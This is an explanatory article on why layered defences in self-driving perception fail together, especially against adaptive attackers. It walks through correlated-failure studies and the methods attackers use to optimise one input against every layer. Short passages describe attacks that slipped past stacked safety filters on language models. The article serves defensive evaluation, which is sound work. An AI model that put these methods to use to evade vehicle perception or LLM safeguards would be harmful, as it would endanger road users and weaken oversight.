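# Why stacked weak defences fail against adaptive attackers in vehicle perception

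## Layered vehicle perception and the argument for multiplying

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that uses sensor data to work out what objects are on the road, where they are and how they move. The data comes from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and neural networks do most of the recognising. *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), describes perception as one of four connected modules. The others are localization, which works out the car's own position, planning, which chooses a path, and control, which steers and brakes. Errors in perception carry through to the other modules. If perception misses an object in the lane, the planner may choose a path through it.

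Every perception component makes mistakes, and an attacker can provoke them, so manufacturers combine several components. A *layer* is one component that can catch an attack or limit its effect, such as a detector, a tracker or an emergency brake. A *stack* is a set of layers where an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of attacks in a stated test that it fails to catch, and the *joint miss rate* is the share that every layer misses. The joint rate is the one that matters on the road. The *multiplication claim* is that the joint miss rate equals the product of the layers' separate miss rates. If it held, manufacturers could calculate the joint rate without testing the whole stack.

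### One traffic cone through the pipeline

A vehicle's camera detector takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Images carry colour and texture but no direct measure of depth. The LiDAR detector takes in a point cloud, the set of 3D positions from which laser pulses bounced back, and outputs 3D boxes. Point clouds record depth and shape but very little information about colour.

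Both detectors discard candidates that score below a cut-off chosen by their designers. In the open-source driving system Autoware, the default LiDAR network keeps objects that score at least 0.35, while one of the camera networks keeps those that score at least 0.2, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. A cone that scored 0.3 from both networks would appear in the camera network's output but not in the LiDAR network's.

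Sensor fusion can merge the raw data, the networks' intermediate features, or the two finished lists of objects. The last option, late fusion, often follows fixed rules about which detections match and which sensor takes priority. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that such rules are easier to debug than a neural network and that engineers can write safety measures directly into them.

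The tracker links detections of the same object across successive frames and estimates the object's velocity. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve detection channels and publishes its tracks ten times a second. If one detector briefly loses the cone, the track persists.

A consistency check looks for contradictions between the outputs of other layers. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, describe two from the research literature. PercepGuard tests whether a tracked object behaves as objects of its class should, and 3D-TC2 compares new detections with the predicted positions of tracked objects. Autoware has a simpler optional check, which deletes a detected object if no obstacle points lie inside it. This removes phantom objects but cannot restore a missing cone.

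The planner receives the resulting list of objects, with their classes, shapes and predicted paths. Autoware also sends it every LiDAR point that does not belong to the ground. By default, a geometric filter selects these points without using a neural network, so an object that no detector recognises, such as the cone, can still reach the planner as a cluster of points.

The emergency brake comes last. The module in Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* predicts the car's own path, searches it for obstacles, and orders a stop if the nearest one is closer than a safety distance *d*. For a stationary obstacle the formula is

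d = v·t + v²/(2a) + offset

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its response time, *a* the deceleration that the formula assumes and the offset a fixed margin. With the default values (1 second, 3 m/s², 2 metres) a car at 10 m/s gets a safety distance of 10 + 16.7 + 2, or about 28.7 metres. But the default path extends only 1.5 seconds ahead, roughly 15 metres at that speed, so the order to stop may come later than the formula would like. Whether the car then stops in time depends on how hard it really brakes, which engineers set separately. The module can take its obstacles from the point cloud, from the perception system's object list, or from both. If it uses only the object list, a cone that is missing from the list is missing for the brake as well.

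A miss means something different at each stage:

| Layer | What counts as a miss for the cone |
|---|---|
| Camera detector | No box overlaps the cone closely enough with a score above the cut-off |
| LiDAR detector | The same, with a box in three dimensions |
| Fusion | The fused list lacks the cone, even if one sensor's detector found it |
| Tracker | No track exists for the cone, or the track lies outside the lane |
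| Consistency check | The check raises no alarm although the cone is missing or has the wrong label |
| Planner | The planned path runs through the cone |
| Emergency brake | The car hits the cone |

A detector's predicted box matches the true box "closely enough", by the standard definition, if the size of their overlap divided by the size of the region they cover together exceeds a threshold.

Testers also usually count a detector's misses per frame and a brake's misses per approach. If a car takes three seconds to reach the cone at ten frames a second, the detector processes thirty frames. A detector that misses three of them has a 10% miss rate, yet the car stops without difficulty. Curran and colleagues complain that attack research has no common measure of success. Some papers count any misclassification as a success, while others require the attack to evade a popular defence. Few establish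 whether the car then does anything dangerous.

### Attackers and their budgets

An *adversarial attack* is an input or physical object designed to make a model give a wrong output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST 2025) calls such attacks on a finished model evasion attacks. Its examples include black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to defeat a sign classifier. Cao and colleagues instead changed an object's shape. They started from a 3D model of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, moved the points of its surface until the car's perception failed to detect it, and printed the result. The printed object is meant to pass for a worn cone.

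A *static attacker* does not take the defence into account. For example, they might design a sticker against a bare camera detector and put it on a parked van, unaware that the approaching car also runs a consistency check. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. They would look for a sticker that makes the detector label the van as something else that could be expected to stand still, so that the check flags nothing. NIST wants developers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks. In a *joint attack*, the strongest kind, the attacker optimises a single attack to defeat all layers of the stack at once.

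How much an attacker knows about the model is separate from whether he is static or adaptive. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. On the road, this could be someone who buys or rents the same car and reverse-engineers its software, or who targets a car that runs open-source code. A *black-box* attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most observe how the system responds, for instance by placing objects in front of a test car and noting when it brakes. *Grey-box* attackers fall in between and might know the type of network but not its parameters. An attacker may know the camera network perfectly and still be static towards the stack because he doesn't know about the emergency brake.

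An attack *transfers* when it is built against one model or layer and also works on another. Black-box attackers often rely on this by training a substitute model, building the attack against it, and then using that attack on the target. When Cao and colleagues shaped objects to attack one camera-LiDAR fusion algorithm and tried them on a different one, the attacks succeeded around 75% of the time on average. Attacks can also transfer between layers in a single car, as a cone shaped to defeat the LiDAR detector may happen to defeat the camera detector too.

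The *attack budget* is the set of limits on the attacker: the size of the change, the physical means, the knowledge, the computing time and the number of tries. One budget might allow a 3D printer, the source code of the fusion algorithm, a few thousand optimisation steps, an object that still looks like a cone and a single night to place it. Another might allow only stickers. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with a copy of the software can run that many easily, but it is very difficult when each query means driving a car towards an object. A miss rate without a stated budget is hard to interpret, because the same detector could miss 10% of attacks under the sticker budget and most attacks under the 3D-printer budget.

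### The running example

Take a car with three layers: a camera detector, a LiDAR detector and an emergency brake. Its developers test each of them and find that each misses 10% of the test attacks. (The figures are hypothetical and make the arithmetic easy.) The multiplication claim gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or a joint miss rate of 0.1%. In terms of 1,000 attacks, the camera detector misses 100. The LiDAR detector catches 90 of those, which leaves ten, and the brake catches nine of the ten. One attack in a thousand gets through, and the developers have improved on any single layer by a factor of a hundred without improving any layer at all.

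The arithmetic is correct. To get from there to a statement about the road, the developers need four premises:

1. Each rate comes from a test against the attacks that will come.
2. All the rates refer to the same population of inputs.
3. The misses are independent.
4. One layer that catches the attack is enough to stop it.

Premise 1 links test results to future performance. A 10% miss rate on stickers in daylight predicts next year's miss rate only if next year's attacks resemble a random draw from the test set. For ordinary hazards, such as faded cones or fog, developers can try to meet this condition by sampling real roads. For attackers, the premise is stronger: either the attacker is static and uses methods the test covered, or the testers attacked each layer with at least as much skill and budget as the real attacker will have.

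Premise 2 concerns the denominators. Suppose the developers measured the camera detector on cones with stickers, the LiDAR detector on laser attacks that inject false points, and the brake on standard approaches to stationary cars. All three 10% figures could be accurate, but their product would be meaningless because no attack appears in more than one test. The premise requires the developers to run the same attacks through every layer and count misses in the same unit. The mixture of frames and approaches described above would already violate it.

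Premise 3 is the one that people usually have in mind when they question the multiplication. Write C, L and B for the events that the camera detector, the LiDAR detector and the brake miss an attack. It is always true that

P(C and L and B) = P(C) × P(L given C) × P(B given C and L)

and independence allows the developers to replace the last two terms with the plain rates P(L) and P(B). In words, the LiDAR detector must catch 90% of the very attacks that defeated the camera detector, and the brake must catch 90% of those that defeated both. The separate rates cannot establish this. Three layers that each miss 10% are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0, where no attack defeats all three, to 10%, where all three miss exactly the same attacks.

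Checking the layers in pairs is not enough either. Suppose each pair of layers jointly misses 1% of attacks, as independence predicts. All three together could still miss as many as 1%, ten times the claimed 0.1%, if every attack that defeats two layers also defeats the third.

Premise 4 holds if any single layer can stop the car by itself. Developers might instead have the car brake only when at least two of the three layers detect an obstacle, to avoid braking for phantoms. The attack then succeeds whenever two or more layers miss the obstacle. Even if premises 1 to 3 hold perfectly, the attack's success rate becomes 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001, or 2.8% rather than 0.1%. The detection must also come early enough to help, and Cao and colleagues add that a car can still be hit from behind after a successful emergency stop.

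### Why developers stack layers anyway

No single layer is good enough. The clearest example is automatic emergency braking, the layer most people would like to rely on. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular car models failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. That figure dates from 2021 or earlier. The US has since required automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles, under a rule clarified in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). But the regulator has moved to postpone the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the regulator's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Carmakers are struggling to meet a standard that requires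 the system to prevent collisions in standard tests, where no one is trying to deceive it.

Autoware's developers list vegetation and traffic cones among the objects that 3D detectors are poor at finding, and offer a separate segmentation network to help. They suggest camera-only detection for distant objects and objects behind trees, where LiDAR does poorly, and radar for objects even farther away. These additions make sense in ordinary driving whatever the joint miss rate, because a second sensor helps if it finds some of what the first one missed, even if their failures are not independent.

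Independence looks plausible, though, because the layers work on different physical principles. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it can mislead a camera network while barely changing the point cloud. Laser spoofing adds false points to the LiDAR data, and when Cao and colleagues wrote, no one had studied whether it also fools camera networks. An attacker with one tool would seem to defeat only one sensor. Using two tools to defeat both would raise his costs, make him easier to notice and require him to synchronise the attacks precisely.

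Designers of fusion systems have built on this reasoning. Their basic assumption, as Cao and colleagues describe it, is that at least one source generally gives the correct result. If an attacker cannot reach every source at once, some fusion rule could always fall back on a clean one. The multiplication claim puts a number on that intuition. It also appeals to developers because testing three layers to a 10% failure rate each takes far less data than testing one stack to 0.1%.

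## Why layers miss the same inputs even without an attacker

The developers can test their third premise, independence, without an attacker. They run the same recorded drives through the camera and LiDAR detectors, then compare the rate at which both miss the same object with the product of their separate miss rates. Software engineers ran this kind of comparison on ordinary programs in the 1980s, and researchers have since run it on neural networks and driving data. The joint failure rate exceeded the product each time, although by very different margins.

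### How correlation changes the arithmetic

For two layers, a single number measures the departure from independence. Record a 1 for each input that a layer misses and a 0 for each that it catches. The *miss correlation*, written φ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two layers' records. It is 0 when there is no association, positive when the layers tend to miss the same inputs and negative when they tend to miss different ones. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

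joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. For records of 0s and 1s, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and a record with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The formula is exact and holds regardless of why the layers fail.

The square root is 0.09 for the two 10% detectors, so if φ is 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4% instead of 1%. The LiDAR detector then misses 64% of the objects that the camera detector misses. Even a φ of 0.11 roughly doubles the joint rate from 1%.

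Correlation between layers raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the layers improve. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that if two layers have the same small miss rate p, and their misses have correlation φ, the joint rate is roughly φp + p². As p falls, the p² term shrinks much faster than the φp term. A φ of 0.01 raises the joint rate only 9% above p² when each layer misses 10% of inputs, but makes it eleven times p² when each misses 0.1%. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore gives a fair estimate only if φ is about as small as p.

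Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to stacked filters around language models and point out two limits. The formula describes two layers that judge the same input, so it does not apply if one layer alters what the next one receives. Also, φ cannot reach 1 unless the miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10% of inputs and another misses 40%, including all of the first layer's misses, φ is only 0.41. They add that stacking can still help when φ is positive. At φ = 0.6, the LiDAR detector still catches 36% of what the camera detector misses, though the developers were counting on 90%.

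### Inputs that are hard for every layer

φ can be well above zero even when separate teams build the two layers without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They worked at NASA on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

Their model assigns each input x a number θ(x), the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. Now draw two programs at random. Because the draws are separate, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the mean of θ², whereas the multiplication claim uses the square of the mean. The gap between them is the variance of θ:

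joint failure rate = p² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

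The effect is much larger when difficulty is more uneven. Suppose that 90% of road scenes are easy and each of the three layers misses the cone in 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps heavy rain at dusk, and there each layer misses it 82% of the time. Every layer still averages 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. Assume further that the layers are perfectly independent within each kind of scene. The share of scenes in which all three miss is

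0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 0.055

or 5.5%, about 55 times the product. Nearly all of these misses come from the hard scenes. Between any two layers φ is 0.64, and extra layers of the same kind help very little. Ten of them would jointly miss 1.4%, which is worse than the 1% that the multiplication claim promises for two. If the car brakes only when two of the three layers agree, it misses the cone in 9.3% of scenes, so the vote is hardly better than a single layer.

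Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a much milder case, in which programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. A majority vote of five programs then cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude. If the failures were independent, it would cut the rate by more than five orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough with independent failures. These figures come from a distribution they chose for illustration, since nobody had yet measured one.

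Their model draws every program from the same population, so all programs find the same inputs hard, but camera and LiDAR detectors are different in kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the camera detector misses 82% of objects in one tenth of scenes (darkness, say), the LiDAR detector misses 82% in a different tenth (dense spray), and each misses 2% everywhere else. Each detector misses 10% on average, but both miss the same object only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. This is the best theoretical case for mixing sensors, and it depends on the two detectors finding different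 scenes hard.

Shared testing may make layers less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Developers who debug the camera and LiDAR detectors on the same difficult scenes could face the same trade-off, because they would fix similar failures in both and leave similar ones behind.

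### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

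Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, about 126 such inputs would be expected, based on the published failure rates. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

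About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Several students computed an angle to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second version failed, the first did too. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

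Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's programs were short classroom exercises (one had only 327 lines), that the development process was casual and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. In their own six-version study, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

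Nearly five years after first reporting the result, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with quite different faults had also failed on the same inputs. They also wrote that none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence, and that the programs in those experiments with published failure rates were no more reliable than theirs. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested 20 more programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

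The reply is partisan, and the objection about size has some merit. Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other programs. But the criticisms are mostly about how many faults the programs had, and better development would not by itself make the remaining failures independent.

The reply also reports that single versions failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while majority votes of three failed on about 40. A designer might well think this seventeenfold improvement worth the expense, but if the versions had failed independently, the votes would have failed on only about one input per million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence where software must almost never fail.

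### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who work with hardware have long had a cruder way to allow for shared failures. A *common cause* is one condition that makes several layers fail together, such as a power cut that stops two pumps. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. Engineers estimate it from past incidents or from checklists about how well the components are separated, and for duplicated hardware they typically use values of up to about 10%. They treat the remaining failures as independent. For n layers with miss rate p this gives

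joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β at 10%, the three layers of the running example have a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. This is roughly eleven times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. The first term does not depend on the number of layers, so adding a fourth or fifth cannot push the joint rate below 1%.

The method's accuracy depends on the value of β. Matching the 6.4% joint miss rate that a φ of 0.6 implies for two layers would require a β of about 63%, far above the usual range. The model also assumes that a common cause always defeats every layer, which is too pessimistic for the rainy scenes above, where each extra layer still catches the cone 18% of the time. Fitting β to two layers there would predict a joint miss rate of 6.7% for three layers, but the true rate is 5.5%.

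Ordinary objects and road conditions can make several layers fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how radar and LiDAR algorithms sometimes struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, so both sensors may miss the same one. A traffic cone is one such object. The paper also gives slippery roads as a case where steering and braking degrade together, so the car may fail to slow down in time despite its fail-safe mechanism. If a stack ends in an emergency brake, a wet road can therefore weaken that last layer while rain weakens the detectors.

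Other conditions affect only one sensor at a time. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of sensor faults, it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated conditions like this. That assumption can fail when software freezes a frame or delays data before fusion, or when an outside disturbance coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. Such combined faults can look like ordinary clutter, so detectors built for single faults may miss them.

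### Neural networks trained apart

Modern layers are trained networks, and developers can vary their training in ways that Knight and Leveson could not vary their students. To measure the effect, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on two standard collections, handwritten letters (EMNIST) and photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10). The two networks in a pair had the same or different training images, architectures and methods for setting the starting weights.

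Different architectures and starting weights barely changed the error correlation. Different training images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters and from about 0.73 to 0.65 on photographs. The letter networks each got about 10% of letters wrong, which closely matches the running example. By the correlation formula, both networks in the most diverse pair, with a correlation of 0.58, fail on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

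The pairs that shared their training images also fail together on 6.5% of letters. Their errors are more correlated, but the individual networks are slightly more accurate, and on letters the two effects cancel out. On photographs the diverse pairs do worse, with about 26% joint failures against 22%. Lowering the correlation φ does little to reduce joint failures if it also raises the individual error rate p.

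The team also checked whether difficulty alone explained the correlation. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how unsure the two networks were. If difficulty were the full explanation, the networks would have failed independently within each group and the correlation would have vanished. Instead, it stayed at 0.23 or higher in every group for the most diverse pairs, and came close to 1 among the images on which the networks were most confident. The networks' uncertainty is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but on this evidence developers cannot restore independence just by sorting scenes into classes.

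They then tried to make the networks more independent by adding a training penalty whenever one leaned towards the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's pooled answer from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Two networks that each get 28% of inputs wrong would both fail on 7.8% even with no correlation, which is worse than the pair trained without the penalty.

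The shortfall was far larger with five networks. All five were wrong on about 4% of letters, whereas this would have happened on fewer than ten letters in a million if their errors had been independent. Training the networks to make independent errors reduced the 4% to 3% at best.

Different inputs helped more than different training. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each of five networks a flat picture of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. All five were still wrong at once on about 3% of digits, roughly thirty times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and training for independence added nothing. Gottschalk and colleagues say these results do not apply directly to camera, LiDAR and radar, which differ physically far more than two views of one digit.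 They also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough to justify multiplying the error rates takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly.

### Camera and LiDAR detectors on real roads

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that printed the cones, ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector over the same scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of sensor recordings from real driving. They recorded whether both detectors, one or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their aim was to improve fusion, but their counts are enough to test whether the two detectors miss objects independently. The product and φ in the table are computed from the published shares.

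| Distance from the car | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Product | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Both detectors miss more as distance grows, which explains part of the overall correlation between their misses. It doesn't explain all of it, since φ stays positive within every distance band. Object type also matters. Among distant pedestrians who returned few laser points, 82% went undetected by both detectors, compared with 31% of all objects. For traffic cones the figure was 38.7%, while the product of the two detectors' separate miss rates was 29.4%.

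The physical difference between the sensors helps somewhat. The overall φ of 0.40 is below the 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues found for networks with the same kind of input, and close to the car it is only 0.16. The LiDAR detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed. The joint miss rate is only about one and a half times the product of the separate miss rates, but mainly because those rates are so high. Two detectors that each missed 10% of objects, with the same φ of 0.40, would jointly miss 4.6%, more than four times the product.

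These miss rates are not crash rates. The detectors had to place an object accurately as well as notice it, so a camera network that saw a cone but misjudged its distance could be counted as missing it. The rates also depend on the pair of detectors and on the cut-offs, as Cao, Jaber and colleagues stress, and they include many distant objects that a car does not need to react to yet. The band from 10 to 30 metres is more relevant because it contains the 28.7-metre safety distance from the braking example. In that band, about one object in five was missed by both detectors in a given frame, although nobody had tampered with the objects.

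## How an attacker who knows the whole stack changes the calculation

Against an attacker, the developers of the running example need premises 1 and 2 as well as independence. Their tests must use the attacks that will come, and every layer must face the same attacks. An adaptive attacker makes it hard to satisfy both premises. If the developers run one fixed collection of attacks through all three layers, the rates describe the same attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to choose from that collection. If they instead design separate attacks against each layer, each rate reflects an attacker who targets that layer, but the camera detector's 10% and the LiDAR detector's 10% refer to different objects.

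### From the average input to the worst one

An ordinary miss rate is an average over the inputs that developers draw, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs. Take a scene *s*, meaning the road, the light, the car's speed and an ordinary cone, and let *A* be the set of all changes to the cone that the attack budget allows. The attacker looks for any member of *A* that the layer misses. The two rates are therefore

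ordinary miss rate = mean over *s* and *a* of miss(*s*, *a*)

attacked miss rate = mean over *s* of the maximum over *a* in *A* of miss(*s*, *a*)

where miss(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the layer misses attack *a* in scene *s* and 0 otherwise.

A detector's miss rate on random patterns can be close to zero while an attacker's success rate is 100%. Suppose that in every scene a detector misses one in a million of the permitted paint patterns. A tester who tries 100,000 random patterns will probably see no misses, yet an attacker with a good search method could succeed in every scene. Neural networks often behave like this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) treat a test as probably faulty if its guided search finds no successful attack on an image but trying 100,000 or more random changes does.

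Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same gap with language models. One of their filters was a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations. It separated harmful from harmless prompts well in an ordinary test, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless ones.

### One attack that beats every layer

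For a given scene, call the permitted attacks that beat a layer that layer's *feasible set*, and write F_C, F_L and F_B for the sets of the camera detector, the LiDAR detector and the brake. If the layers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input, the stack falls in that scene exactly when

F_C ∩ F_L ∩ F_B is not empty

or in words, when at least one permitted attack belongs to all three sets.

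A simple case has two dials. The attacker can set the strength of a painted pattern on the cone and the depth of a dent in it, each from 0 to 10, so every design is a point in a square. Suppose the camera detector misses every cone with a pattern of 9 or more, and the LiDAR detector misses every cone with a dent of 9 or more. The square then divides as follows, with each region's share of the area in brackets:

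| | Pattern below 9 | Pattern 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Dent 9 or more | Only the LiDAR detector misses (9%) | Both miss (1%) |
| Dent below 9 | Neither misses (81%) | Only the camera detector misses (9%) |

Each detector misses 10% of the designs and both miss 1%, so for designs drawn at random φ is exactly 0, and an experiment like Knight and Leveson's would find no evidence against independence. But an attacker who knows both layers chooses a design from the top right corner, which both detectors miss, and beats them every time. If the developers add a brake that misses 10% of designs, including 10% of those in the corner, the region that all three layers miss shrinks to 0.1% of the square, exactly the figure the multiplication claim gives. An attacker who knows all three layers can still beat the stack by choosing a design from that region, however small it is.

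A real attacker who can move every point of a 3D model can adjust far more than two parameters. The extra parameters make blind search harder, but they probably also give a guided search more ways to get past all the layers at once.

The geometry can also favour the developers. Suppose the attacker controls only the cone's shade. The camera detector misses the palest cones, which blend into a concrete road, and the LiDAR detector misses the darkest, which reflect too little laser light. An attacker who targets either detector alone can make it miss the cone in every scene, so both attacked miss rates are 100%, and so is their product. But no shade makes both detectors miss the cone, so the joint miss rate is zero.

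The layers' separate attacked miss rates give only an upper limit on the stack's. If one layer withstands every permitted attack in a scene, the stack does too, so the stack's attacked miss rate cannot exceed that of its best layer. If attackers can beat each of three layers in 90% of scenes, multiplying the rates gives 73%, but the stack's true rate could be anything from 0 to 90%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that researchers easily confuse two layers that each fall to some attack with two layers that fall to the same attack. They admit that an earlier version of their work attacked each filter separately and then described filters that "fail on the same inputs". They argue that neither measurement predicts what an attacker achieves against the assembled stack. In their experiments, estimates combined from separate measurements of each filter were lower than the attacker's measured success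 rate against the stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

An emergency brake that reads only the fused object list adds no protection against an attack that keeps a cone off that list, because the brake misses the cone too. If the brake reads the LiDAR points directly, the attacker must also design the cone so that it returns too few points or returns them in the wrong place.

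### How the attacker searches for it

An attacker with a copy of the software can turn the search into an optimisation problem. The usual starting point is a loss, a single number that falls as the attack improves. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe two ways to extend it to several layers. One adds a penalty for every layer that still resists:

loss(*a*) = size(*a*) + *c* × [penalty_C(*a*) + penalty_L(*a*) + penalty_B(*a*)]

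where *c* sets how much a successful attack matters compared with a small change. The other replaces the sum with the largest of the layers' outputs. He and colleagues used it against three detectors of manipulated images, where an alarm from any one of them was enough to reject the image. If the largest output is below the alarm level, so are the other two.

An attacker who simply minimises the sum of the networks' scores can end up with an object that one of them still detects. Autoware's cut-offs are 0.2 for one of the camera networks and 0.35 for the LiDAR network. A cone that scores 0.01 and 0.40 has a sum of 0.41, while a cone that scores 0.19 and 0.34 has a sum of 0.53. The search would therefore choose the first cone, which the LiDAR network detects, over the second, which escapes both. The remedy is to penalise only the amount by which each score exceeds its cut-off, which gives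 0.05 for the first cone and 0 for the second. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They found that many designers had tested their defences with inconsistent losses, with which even a perfect optimiser can fail to find a successful attack.

The optimiser then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the attacker slightly adjusted each dial. It moves all the dials a little in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls them back if the change exceeds the budget, and repeats these steps up to about a thousand times.

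Some parts of a vehicle's pipeline, such as a cut-off, a fusion rule that either matches two boxes or doesn't, and a brake that either fires or doesn't, give the same output after a tiny change to the cone, so their gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real pipeline forwards, so that the outcome is genuine, and substituting a similar smooth function only when they calculate the gradient. For a cut-off, the attacker could replace the step with a steep ramp. The gradients are slightly wrong but still useful over many iterations. When the team used the smooth substitute for the forward run too, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

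If a layer behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws. Ten draws were enough against one defence that Athalye et al. studied. An attacker can also leave a layer that is hard to differentiate out of the gradient. He et al. did this with a step that reduced the number of colours in an image, then checked whether each candidate image also got past that step. Tramèr et al. note that search methods that use only a model's outputs sometimes succeed where gradients mislead.

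The attacker may still fail to find an attack in the common region. If the search fails, either no such attack exists or the search was poor, and a tester can't tell which from the failure alone.

### How weak attacks overstate a defence

Designers have repeatedly judged a defence strong because their tests searched poorly for attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose designers claimed that they withstood attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, which stalled standard attacks, and their designers counted this as robustness. With the techniques above, the team defeated six completely and one partially. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged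 over the random choices cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

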